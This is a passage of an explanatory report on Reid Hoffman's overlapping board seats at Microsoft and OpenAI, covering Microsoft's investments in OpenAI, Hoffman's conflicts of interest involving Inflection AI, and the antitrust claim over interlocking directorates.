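# Reid Hoffman's Microsoft board seat and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership

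## How did Reid Hoffman come to sit on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI?

Reid Hoffman, an American entrepreneur, co-founded the professional networking site LinkedIn in 2003 and has long invested through the venture capital firm Greylock. He was also an early donor to OpenAI, the artificial intelligence laboratory that began as a nonprofit in December 2015 and later released ChatGPT. Hoffman joined Microsoft's board of directors in March 2017. He also sat on OpenAI's board for roughly four years, ending in February 2023. During those years, Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied computing power for its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business.

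Microsoft gave Hoffman a board seat after it bought his company, and OpenAI gave him one after he had helped keep it funded.

### The LinkedIn sale and the Microsoft seat

Microsoft announced its purchase of LinkedIn in June 2016 and completed it that December. The price was $26.2 billion, according to GeekWire (2026), a Seattle technology news site. Hoffman was chairman of LinkedIn's board at the time. He had not been an employee since 2009, but he kept an office next to chief executive Jeff Weiner's and took part in projects such as LinkedIn's entry into China.

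The sale eliminated the board Hoffman chaired, so he needed another formal tie to the company. In *The Mission Continues*, a post published the day he joined Microsoft's board, he wrote that he discussed this after the deal closed with Weiner, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, its co-founder Bill Gates, its chairman John Thompson and others. They concluded that a directorship would make the best use of him. Hoffman said he accepted because he wanted to keep helping LinkedIn with its mission, which he described as raising the economic productivity of working people and their employers, and because he expected to contribute more broadly as Microsoft built up its presence in Silicon Valley.

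Hoffman used the term "AI" only once there, in a phrase about Microsoft weaving "social, AI, and other technologies" into its products. Otherwise, he came closest to the subject when he imagined an assistant like Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant at the time, suggesting which LinkedIn connections a user should pursue. He did not mention OpenAI. Vanian (2017), in *LinkedIn Co-founder Reid Hoffman Just Joined Microsoft’s Board*, published a statement from Nadella on 14 March 2017 that praised Hoffman's "ability to identify disruptive technologies" but did not mention OpenAI either.

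Microsoft and OpenAI were already doing business some months before Hoffman joined Microsoft's board. In an August 2016 email, included in court exhibits that GeekWire reviewed in 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and later its chief executive, reported that he had negotiated $50 million worth of computing from Microsoft over three years. The companies announced a partnership that November. Neither Hoffman nor Nadella gave this relationship as a reason for the appointment, and everything they said on record fits the plain explanation that the seat came with the LinkedIn deal.

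A company's directors oversee its executives on behalf of the shareholders and vote on its largest commitments. In June 2019, for example, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had to ask the board to approve the first $1 billion for OpenAI, according to GeekWire's report of Scott's later court testimony. Microsoft's shareholders elect the directors every year, and in an uncontested election each candidate needs a majority of the votes cast. The board met nine times in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Microsoft.

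Most of the directors are independent, which Microsoft's *Board Committees* defines as having no relationship that the board believes would interfere with their independent judgment. The independent directors spend part of each quarterly meeting talking without executives present. Microsoft says in its answers to shareholders that only independent directors may serve on the board's four committees. Hoffman served on one of these, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which oversees Microsoft's work on environmental sustainability and corporate social responsibility, so the board must have classed him as independent.

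### When he joined OpenAI's board

Hoffman had backed OpenAI from its founding in 2015, first as a donor. According to OpenAI, he became much more important to it in late 2017, when he covered salaries and operations after Elon Musk, a co-founder and major donor, held back funding during an argument over who would control a planned for-profit company. OpenAI published that account while in dispute with Musk, but it had already told its supporters on 20 February 2018, before the dispute, that Hoffman was "significantly increasing his contribution" (OpenAI, 2018).

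In that announcement, OpenAI named its board, and Hoffman was not on it. The members were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky, with one more director to follow soon.

It is unclear exactly when Hoffman joined OpenAI's board. His farewell post, *My five years on the OpenAI board* (Hoffman, 2023), is dated 3 March 2023 in his website's archive. Counting back five years gives March 2018, a few weeks after the announcement that left him out. OpenAI's tax filings suggest a later start. *Openai Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofits, reproduces the lists of directors from OpenAI's annual returns, and Hoffman appears in every list from 2019 to 2023 but not in those for 2016 to 2018.

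OpenAI's 2018 list includes people who served only part of the year, such as Musk, who left that February, and Tasha McCauley, who joined in November, according to the California news site Piedmont Exedra. If Hoffman had taken his seat at any point in 2018, his name should be there too, but it is missing. A start in 2017, the year he joined Microsoft's board, fits the evidence even less well, because the February 2018 announcement would also contradict it.

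The earliest firm evidence that Hoffman sat on OpenAI's board dates from 11 March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced a new corporate structure and named him among the directors. He is also on the list that TechCrunch printed that month, but that list has Sue Yoon where the one on OpenAI's website has Shivon Zilis, which suggests that somebody edited the page later.

At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, Scott testified that he learned over dinner with Altman in Menlo Park that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board. Scott placed the dinner later in 2018. A filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), put it at about November. Hoffman most likely agreed to join in late 2018 and took his seat between 1 January and 11 March 2019. "Five years" would then be a generous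 rounding, or perhaps a count of the calendar years in which he served.

Hoffman announced on 3 March 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI's board, giving his investments in other AI companies as the reason. However, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists him as "Director Through February 6, 2023", almost four weeks before the announcement.

Hoffman therefore held both seats from 11 March 2019 at the latest until 6 February 2023, just under three years and eleven months. If his term at OpenAI began around the time of Scott's dinner, the overlap was closer to four years and three months. In either case, he was a director of both organisations when Microsoft made all three of its large investments in OpenAI, in July 2019, March 2021 and January 2023.

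### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's three investments

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a new structure to try to raise a great deal of money without giving investors control. It expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, which donations were unlikely to cover. It therefore set up a partnership, OpenAI LP, under the original nonprofit and moved most of its staff there. Investors and employees could share in the partnership's profits up to a fixed multiple, and any profits beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a capped-profit company.

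OpenAI capped the returns of its first-round investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI said it expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, whose first duty was to OpenAI's charter rather than to its investors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the nonprofit's mission might conflict, including any decision to pay investors. Hoffman joined the board as the partnership was taking shape, and his charitable foundation was one of its first investors, alongside the venture firm Khosla Ventures.

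Microsoft invested four months later and received exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. It got no seat on OpenAI's board, and Hoffman did not sit there as its representative. But according to an internal OpenAI memo among the exhibits that GeekWire reviewed, Microsoft did get approval rights over major decisions such as a merger or a change of structure. Those decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

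Two more investments followed, each with its own cap:

| Date | Microsoft's commitment | Cap on its return | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | up to $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times, rising by 20% a year | $60 billion at the start |

The multiples come from the filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quoted. The lawyers were arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so they had reason to make the caps look loose, but the figures are specific and the sums invested match GeekWire's account. Heath's heading gives the ceiling on the first investment as $500 billion, but that figure comes from Scott's description of OpenAI's new structure to Nadella in November 2018, months before Microsoft agreed to its own terms.

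The three ceilings total $92 billion on $13 billion invested. The 2023 ceiling was also designed to rise by 20% a year. If that increase compounded, $60 billion would become $72 billion after one year and about $124 billion after four. Musk's lawyers wrote that, under the same agreement, Microsoft would take 49% of OpenAI's profits and the nonprofit 2% until the outside investors had received the full $261 billion due to them. The nonprofit was entitled to whatever was left after that.

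Hood had raised this problem in an email to Nadella, Scott and other executives on 14 July 2019, days before the companies announced the first deal. She wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also pointed out that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling it Azure services, which the cap did not cover, than from any capped return on its investment.

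Hood's judgment seems right on the arithmetic. A cap of 20 times would limit returns only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, and in 2019 it had about 100 employees and no commercial products. OpenAI did later reach that sort of value, but by then the caps were being phased out. On 28 October 2025 it completed a reorganisation that replaced the capped-profit company with one in which investors hold ordinary stakes. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, became a minority shareholder, and Microsoft received about 27% of a business valued at $500 billion. That stake was worth about $135 billion on paper, well above the $92 billion at which the old caps had started.

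### Leaving Microsoft's board

Hoffman stayed on Microsoft's board for more than three years after he left OpenAI's. On 2 June 2026 he told Microsoft that he would not stand for re-election at that year's annual shareholder meeting. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice a US public company must file when a director leaves, states that his decision did not result from any disagreement with management over the company's operations, policies or practices.

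Hoffman said he was leaving Microsoft's board to go back to building a company. He co-founded Manas AI, a start-up that uses AI to look for cancer drugs, and told Nadella in a recorded conversation that it was making such progress that "I think I need to get back to founder mode". Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026) reported the remark on 5 June, the day Microsoft filed its notice.

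Shareholders had not forced Hoffman out; they re-elected him with 99.07% of the vote at the December 2025 meeting, according to results published by Microsoft (2025). The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative shareholder group, had campaigned against his re-election three years running, citing his political activities among other things, with little effect.

Microsoft has since nominated John Collison, co-founder of the payments firm Stripe, to its board, according to *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026), which cites the October proxy statement sent to shareholders before they vote. Shareholders will vote at an online meeting on 8 December 2026 at 8:30 a.m. Pacific time, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page. Hoffman remains a director until then.

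## What did Hoffman do to bring Microsoft and OpenAI together?

Altman gave Hoffman much of the credit for Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, and Hoffman has said he helped the two companies trust each other, but neither went into detail. Microsoft's emails and memos from the time show other reasons for investing, mainly fear of falling behind Google. Hoffman certainly put money into OpenAI when it was short of backers, which may also have resolved a doubt that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had about the lab.

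### Altman's and Hoffman's own accounts

Altman's remark comes from a private exchange in October 2022 with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, its president. Alex Heath (2026) reported it in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, drawing on thousands of pages of court evidence that had become public the week before. Sutskever felt "betrayed" because Hoffman had co-founded a competing AI company, and Altman replied by listing points for and against Hoffman.

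Altman, as quoted by Heath, wrote in Hoffman's favour that he was "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done", had "generally been quite helpful with MSFT related stuff" and had supported OpenAI "in a moment where no one else would".

This is the strongest evidence that Hoffman helped make the deal. Altman had negotiated with Microsoft himself, so he knew who had helped, and he was writing to two colleagues who had been there and could have corrected him. But he was partly defending Hoffman to an angry co-founder, which may have made him generous. He was also looking back more than three years, and he did not say what Hoffman had done.

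Altman almost certainly meant the July 2019 investment when he referred to "the first MSFT deal." The companies had agreed to a smaller computing deal in 2016, but Altman negotiated it with Musk's approval, before Hoffman sat on either board.

On 17 June 2026, shortly after Hoffman announced that he was leaving Microsoft's board, Rana el Kaliouby asked him in an interview what stood out from his time there. He named the LinkedIn acquisition, Microsoft's purchase of the software development site GitHub, and "facilitating conversations of trust between OpenAI and Microsoft", according to the transcript of Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*.

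That is first-hand, but it is one phrase in a list of career highlights, with no dates or names, and el Kaliouby did not ask him to expand on it. Hoffman also claimed less than Altman did for him, since people can have trusting conversations without reaching a deal. He gave a hint of how he works when he said that he and Nadella had discussed strategy by phone that same day and that he expected to keep helping after he left the board.

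### Early dealings, 2016 to 2018

Microsoft and OpenAI came together without Hoffman. On 12 December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding with Amazon's cloud business among its donors, Nadella asked his team, "Did we get called to participate?" GeekWire found the message in the court exhibits, along with a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016. Amazon was then selling OpenAI $50 million worth of computing for $10 million, under a contract due for renewal that September. Nadella approached Altman, and OpenAI moved to Azure.

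In an October 2025 interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2025), Nadella gave a slightly different account, tracing the relationship to a 2016 email in which Musk asked him for Azure credits. Neither account mentions Hoffman.

Musk and Altman also approached Nadella directly in 2017, when Hoffman was already a Microsoft director. In June, Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's newest chips so that OpenAI could train a system to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Altman sent a formal pitch in August. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google.

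Relations got worse over the winter. By January 2018 another Microsoft executive, Brett Tanzer, had told Altman he was struggling to find anyone inside the company to sponsor a larger deal. Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning a supply of interchangeable computer chips. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, had proposed a research collaboration to Brockman and sensed little interest. One of Scott's few arguments for keeping OpenAI happy was that it might otherwise go to Amazon and speak badly of Azure.

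Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board throughout this period, and by the end of it he was also covering OpenAI's salaries. He was probably not involved in the discussions about OpenAI's discount, because executives ordinarily handle discounts for cloud customers, and nothing in the emails that GeekWire describes suggests that the matter reached the directors. If he was pressing Microsoft to do more for OpenAI, he did not succeed.

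### Scott's email and the dinner in Menlo Park

On 7 March 2018, Scott emailed Nadella and others about OpenAI's plans for a commercial arm. He wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about the plans. He could not imagine that the donors had paid to gather researchers for an open project so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for-profit thing on its back".

Musk's lawyers later presented the email as a sign that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission. Scott explained it differently when he testified in May 2026, according to GeekWire, which followed the court's audio stream. He said he had been asking whether OpenAI was in a position to pursue the plans it was pitching. OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google, and he worried that more talks would be "a big distraction". He said the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, not Musk.

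If so, Scott was wondering in an email what a friend on Microsoft's board thought. If Hoffman had been carrying messages between the two companies at the time, Scott would hardly have needed to wonder.

Scott got his answer later that year, at the dinner where he learned that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's for-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board. Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive, were also there. Scott also learned that OpenAI was raising $500 million and that Altman was leaving Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he ran, to lead OpenAI full time.

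The news about Hoffman could have reassured Microsoft in two ways, though this is an inference. Scott had worried in March that donors might object to the commercial plans, but Hoffman was a major donor who knew about them and was putting in more money. Microsoft would also have someone it knew well on the board that controlled OpenAI. In GeekWire's report, however, Scott does not say that either point changed his mind. He testified that Microsoft still had "a substantial amount of diligence" to do on the technology, finances, law and OpenAI's governance.

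Scott's sworn testimony is direct evidence of what he was thinking, but he was recalling an email from eight years earlier. His answer also suited Microsoft, which Musk was suing for helping OpenAI betray its donors. That claim looks weaker if the donor Scott was worried about turned out to be a willing investor. The email itself says "donors", plural, and names no one.

Scott may also have misremembered what he knew about OpenAI. He testified that when he wrote the email he did not know whether OpenAI released its technology as open source, but Musk's lawyer then produced an earlier email in which Horvitz had told Scott that OpenAI was sharing its work openly. Still, Scott could plausibly have had Hoffman in mind, since OpenAI had announced just two weeks before Scott's email that Hoffman was increasing his contribution.

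### How much Hoffman invested

In March 2019, OpenAI named Hoffman's charitable foundation as an investor and did not mention a personal stake by Hoffman. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in that first round, so the foundation committed its money before Microsoft did.

OpenAI did not say how much the foundation put in. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm was in the same round, told Fortune (2026) that he invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. That was twice his largest first investment in 40 years, and he sent his fund's backers a letter of apology for how "foolhardy" it looked.

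Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the money from OpenAI's outside partners, so the total was about $1.18 billion, of which about $176 million came from everyone except Microsoft. Subtracting Khosla's $50 million leaves about $126 million for Hoffman's foundation and all the other early investors together, which is a rough upper limit on the foundation's contribution. This assumes that the 85% was calculated on Microsoft's full $1 billion and Khosla's full $50 million.

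On the same assumptions, OpenAI had raised only about a third of the $500 million that Scott heard about at dinner, which would explain why it needed Microsoft so badly. Khosla said Musk had held back most of a promised $1 billion while demanding control, and that Altman then looked for someone to rescue OpenAI. Altman told the jury in 2026 that Musk's departure had raised "questions about what this would mean for our funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

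Altman's phrase "no one else would" fits late 2017, when Hoffman was paying salaries, better than it fits the for-profit round, which Khosla also joined. Whichever he meant, Hoffman helped the Microsoft deal by keeping OpenAI going until Microsoft was ready to invest.

### Why Microsoft invested in 2019

In early 2018 Scott doubted that OpenAI's goodwill was worth what OpenAI was asking for, but by mid-2019 he was arguing for a billion-dollar investment. He explained why in a four-page email to Nadella and Gates that June, with the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI". *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) describes the heavily redacted version released in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

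Scott admitted that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of Google's and OpenAI's efforts with game-playing systems. He then found that Microsoft could not easily copy the equipment Google had built to train language models. Microsoft had needed about six months to train one of its own models because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded Scott's email to Hood, the finance chief, as the reason "why I want us to do this".

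Scott and Hood made much the same case to Microsoft's board that month, in the confidential memo asking it to approve the $1 billion. They wrote that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. In an appendix, Scott warned that without OpenAI, Microsoft's "gaps in experience and talent" would make its own programme slow and risky.

The memo also gave a commercial reason. Scott wanted what he called a "frontier AI workload" on Azure. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A customer training such models would place enough demand on Azure to show Microsoft what it had to build. Google already had users like this in its own laboratories. Within six months of the deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built their first AI supercomputer together, which OpenAI later used to train GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

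Nadella has given a similar account. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he said Gates had been clear about "wanting us to just do our own" AI work. Nadella said he and Scott drove the decision because they had concluded that OpenAI's research on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. In 2025 he recalled Gates telling him, "you're going to burn this billion dollars". But he also said "it was not that hard to convince anyone that this is an important area", as Fortune (2025) reported.

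Musk's lawyers wrote that the board at first approved $2 billion, which may refer to the option for a second billion in the final agreement. If the directors were that willing, the deal did not depend on Hoffman persuading them.

This evidence is better than Altman's message for explaining why Microsoft wanted to invest, because Scott and Hood were writing at the time, to the people who would decide. It is less useful for explaining how the two sides reached a deal. Scott and Hood had no reason to tell the board that one of its members had been talking to Altman. Hoffman could have vouched for each side to the other, or helped them over an obstacle late in the talks, without this appearing in a memo about Google and Azure. That would fit Altman's message, in which Altman credits Hoffman with getting the deal "done" but does not say that it was Hoffman's idea.

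GeekWire's history of the negotiations, drawn from more than 200 documents, never mentions Hoffman. But GeekWire cautions that the exhibits are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support its claims. Musk's lawyers had some reason to include emails showing a Microsoft director at work inside OpenAI, because they were arguing that Microsoft controlled it. But they also had a reason to leave Hoffman out, because he was a big donor who welcomed the for-profit company, which was awkward for a case about betrayed donors. The conversations Hoffman describes may also never have been in writing.

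### The 2021 and 2023 investments

There is very little evidence of what Hoffman did in the two later rounds. Altman wrote that Hoffman had been "quite helpful" with Microsoft matters. He wrote this after the 2021 deal and while the 2023 deal was under negotiation, so the comment must cover some of that period, but it does not mention either deal.

The surviving messages show Altman dealing directly with Microsoft's executives. In February 2021 he told them that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In August 2022, at Nadella's suggestion, Gates hosted a dinner at his home near Seattle, where Altman demonstrated GPT-4 to Scott and a handful of senior researchers. This account of the dinner comes from a draft of an unpublished book that Nadella was co-writing, and the passage that Heath quotes does not mention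 Hoffman being there.

That same year Altman told OpenAI's staff that Nadella and Scott had said the company needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment. Mira Murati, an OpenAI executive, recorded the target in her notes. By January 2023 Nadella was texting Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT subscriptions. The two men had little need for an intermediary by then, although Hoffman may still have advised one or both of them in private.

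### The call after Altman's firing

Hoffman was useful to Nadella again on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Hoffman had left that board nine months earlier. Natasha Mascarenhas of The Information reported that Nadella called him within minutes of the announcement to ask whether he knew of any explanation beyond the board's statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid". She attributed this to one unnamed person familiar with the exchange.

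Mascarenhas described Hoffman as an "informal emissary" between the companies at critical moments, but with "a limit to his influence". Her article's headline credits him with calming nerves at Microsoft. Her account is second-hand, but it agrees with what Altman and Hoffman have each said. It also gives the only specific example of Hoffman acting as a go-between, when Nadella wanted to understand OpenAI's directors and turned to Hoffman, who had served with them.

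Microsoft's executives handled the rest of the crisis directly with Altman. Nadella texted him the next morning that he had an idea, and by that evening Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Nadella later confirmed that taking on OpenAI's staff would have cost about $25 billion.

On 21 November Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible members of a new OpenAI board. Nadella and Scott rejected some names and suggested others. Smith thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, but Altman was willing to accept him. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and OpenAI announced Altman's return that night.

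## Did his roles conflict, and how were the conflicts handled?

Hoffman's roles conflicted in several ways, and OpenAI and Microsoft handled the conflicts differently. He left OpenAI's board in early 2023, after co-founding a competitor, Inflection AI. He stayed on Microsoft's board for more than three years after that, during which Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid to license its technology.

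A person has a conflict of interest when their duty to one organisation may compete with another duty or a personal stake. Directors can have one without doing anything wrong. The usual remedy, short of resigning, is recusal, which means stepping out of a discussion or vote. Douglas Chia, a governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, described the process to Meyer (2023) in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*. The director discloses the conflict, the board decides how to handle it, and the director usually keeps both roles and leaves the room when the subject comes up.

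It is unclear whether Hoffman did this for the two decisions where it mattered most, Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI and its deal with Inflection.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

In June 2019, when Microsoft's board considered investing $1 billion in OpenAI, Hoffman had a duty to seek good terms for both Microsoft's shareholders and OpenAI's nonprofit. His foundation had also already invested in the company that would receive the money. Both sides wanted a deal, but they had opposing interests in the cap on Microsoft's return and the rights to OpenAI's technology.

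Both companies knew about the overlap, which OpenAI had made public that March.

Scott and Hood's memo to the directors shows why recusal might not have been enough. In it, they described how far behind Google they thought Microsoft was, which anyone negotiating for OpenAI would have wanted to know. If Hoffman received the memo, he had this information whether or not he stayed for the vote, though receiving it would not show that he passed it on.

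OpenAI restricted voting by directors with a financial stake. Because of his foundation's investment, these restrictions might have kept Hoffman out of OpenAI's vote on the Microsoft deal, but they did not cover seats on an investor's board.

Musk's lawyers later argued in their *Second Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2025) that the shared director was one reason to believe Microsoft knew what OpenAI owed Musk as a donor.

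### OpenAI and Inflection AI

Hoffman co-founded Inflection in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Greylock, Hoffman's venture capital firm, incubated Inflection. The company trained its own large language models and released a chatbot called Pi in May 2023, so it competed with OpenAI on both models and products.

OpenAI's directors saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, more than six months before its release. Heath quoted a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in which Helen Toner, one of those directors, mentioned the demonstration. If Hoffman attended, he saw OpenAI's most important unreleased model while he was also a co-founder of a rival laboratory.

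Hoffman told Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, about Inflection, but he seems to have thought it would cause no trouble. In October 2022, Sutskever complained of feeling betrayed and quoted Hoffman as having told him, "I could not possibly imagine you'd find it objectionable".

Altman's reply was more forgiving. He called Hoffman "generally a good board member" who cared much more about OpenAI than about Inflection. But he thought Hoffman liked "collecting" status, and that the appeal of calling himself a co-founder had led him to make "an uncareful decision". Altman added that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back its competitors.

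Toner testified that between the summer of 2022 and April 2023 OpenAI's directors had several conversations about which conflicts were acceptable, because many current and potential directors were involved with other AI companies. They decided that a director could not be closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. Hoffman had plainly crossed that line, but in the testimony that Heath quoted, Toner was explaining why another director, Adam D'Angelo, had not.

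In March 2023, Hoffman announced that he was leaving OpenAI's board. According to Meyer, he said he wanted to invest in companies that used OpenAI's technology, and he also mentioned Inflection. Albergotti (2023) gave a different account in *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board*, published eight months later, two days after the board fired Altman. People familiar with the matter told him that Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and was "adamant" about it. One of them said Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, telling people that it existed largely to help Suleyman.

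Albergotti's sources were anonymous, Altman did not respond to him, and Hoffman declined to comment. But the story has some support. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California mentioned interviews in which Hoffman suggested he was unhappy about resigning. Altman also had little to gain from inventing a conflict, since he was losing a director who thought well of him. The board shrank from nine members to six in the months after Hoffman left, which made it easier for four of them to dismiss Altman that November.

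### OpenAI and Greylock's start-ups

In public, Hoffman emphasised the milder conflict. Greylock invests in many AI start-ups, and some of them would be OpenAI's customers. An OpenAI director with money in those start-ups might favour them over other customers, or learn that OpenAI was about to launch a product that would put one of them out of business.

Hoffman disclosed this conflict when he left OpenAI's board, and leaving removed it. But the board probably would not have required him to resign over it, judging by the case of D'Angelo, who stayed on the board while running Quora, whose product Poe gave users access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. Altman later wrote that D'Angelo had recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave.

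Altman had been less relaxed about D'Angelo in April 2023, when he told the board that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large. Brockman complained that having a customer on the board made internal communication difficult. Toner objected that Quora did not train its own models, and she suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted to remove a director who was becoming more active. D'Angelo's case suggests that Hoffman could have stayed on OpenAI's board while investing in its customers, perhaps with some recusals, if he had not also helped found Inflection.

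### Microsoft's deal with Inflection

Hoffman kept his Microsoft seat after he co-founded Inflection, although Inflection's AI assistant, Pi, competed with Microsoft's Copilot. Greylock also backed Tome AI, whose presentation software competed with PowerPoint, and Hoffman had joined Tome's board in 2021.

Microsoft's shareholders could not rely on the annual proxy statement to learn about a director's interests in the company's competitors. US securities rules require a company to disclose significant transactions with a business in which a director is involved, but Meyer found that they do not require it to disclose such interests.

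In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman from Inflection, until then a competitor, to run its consumer AI work. It also hired a third co-founder, Karén Simonyan, and most of the staff. Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology, reportedly for about $650 million, but bought no shares in the company. Inflection gave up on Pi as a consumer product and began building chatbots for businesses. Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, noted that the talks with Suleyman had apparently gone on for months, and that Nadella told Altman only the day before the announcement.

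Microsoft's deal with Inflection was Hoffman's most direct conflict. As a Microsoft director he should have wanted Microsoft to pay as little as possible, but as a co-founder of Inflection he had reason to want it to pay more. He wrote on LinkedIn that "all of Inflection's investors will have a good outcome today" and that he expected more to come. Robison could not tell whether he meant a payment. The reported fee was half the $1.3 billion that Inflection had raised the year before, so it could not have repaid the investors in full by itself.

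Robison wrote that Hoffman would "no doubt" have had to recuse himself if Microsoft had bought Inflection outright, but that the deal was not an acquisition. That distinction should not have mattered, because the reason for recusal was that Microsoft was paying a large sum to a company one of its directors had co-founded.

Seven months later, Microsoft still classed Hoffman as an independent director. Its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024) lists 11 of the 12 board candidates as independent, all except Nadella. Shareholders cannot tell from that label whether a director took part in a particular decision.

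The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger, but it cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Its review did not cover Hoffman's duties to Microsoft's shareholders.

### Was it legal to sit on both boards?

Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, claimed that Hoffman's seats on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI broke Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust provision. Section 8 bars interlocking directorates, in which one person, or one company's representatives, serve on the boards of two competing companies, subject to size thresholds and exceptions.

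Some parts of the test are easy to apply. Hoffman held both seats at the same time, and both organisations were corporations. Section 8 appears to cover privately held companies too, although Meyer wrote that it covers only publicly traded ones, which would have excluded OpenAI. The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) quotes the law as applying to "any two corporations" that meet its other conditions. The agencies also listed Tencent's removal of two directors from Epic Games, a privately held company, among their recent successes.

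It is harder to show that Microsoft and OpenAI competed while Hoffman served on both boards. The *Second Amended Complaint* relies on competition between Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and on 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot it later renamed Copilot. According to OpenAI's tax filing, Hoffman's term on its board had ended the day before. Even if he stayed until he announced his departure, he held both seats for less than four weeks after Microsoft's chatbot launched.

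Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, had been available since June 2021. xAI could also argue that the companies were competing to sell access to AI models before either had a chatbot. A court would also have to decide whether OpenAI's nonprofit, on whose board Hoffman sat, counted as a competitor even though its subsidiaries sold the products.

Under the 2024 thresholds, the ban applied only if each company had more than $48,559,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits. It did not apply if either company's competitive sales, meaning its sales in competition with the other, were below $4,855,900 or below 2% of its total sales. It also did not apply if competitive sales were below 4% of total sales at both companies.

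The 2% exception looks like a serious obstacle for xAI. Microsoft's revenue rose 16% to $245 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, so it was about $211 billion the year before, when Hoffman left OpenAI. Two per cent of that is about $4.2 billion. Microsoft would have needed to sell that much in competition with OpenAI, whose own revenue target at the time was $100 million. xAI's lawyers asserted "on information and belief" that the companies passed the test, but they would have to persuade a court to count a very broad range of Microsoft's products to reach that figure.

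The law also allows a one-year grace period for a director who was eligible when elected but whose companies later became competitors. This could have covered Hoffman if the rivalry began only in the winter of 2022–23. Overall, the claim against him looks weak, although no court has ruled on any of these points.

### What happened to Musk's claim

Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024 and added xAI, Hoffman and the Section 8 claim that November. The claim also covered Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who was a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the claim was moot because neither Hoffman nor Templeton still had any role on its board.

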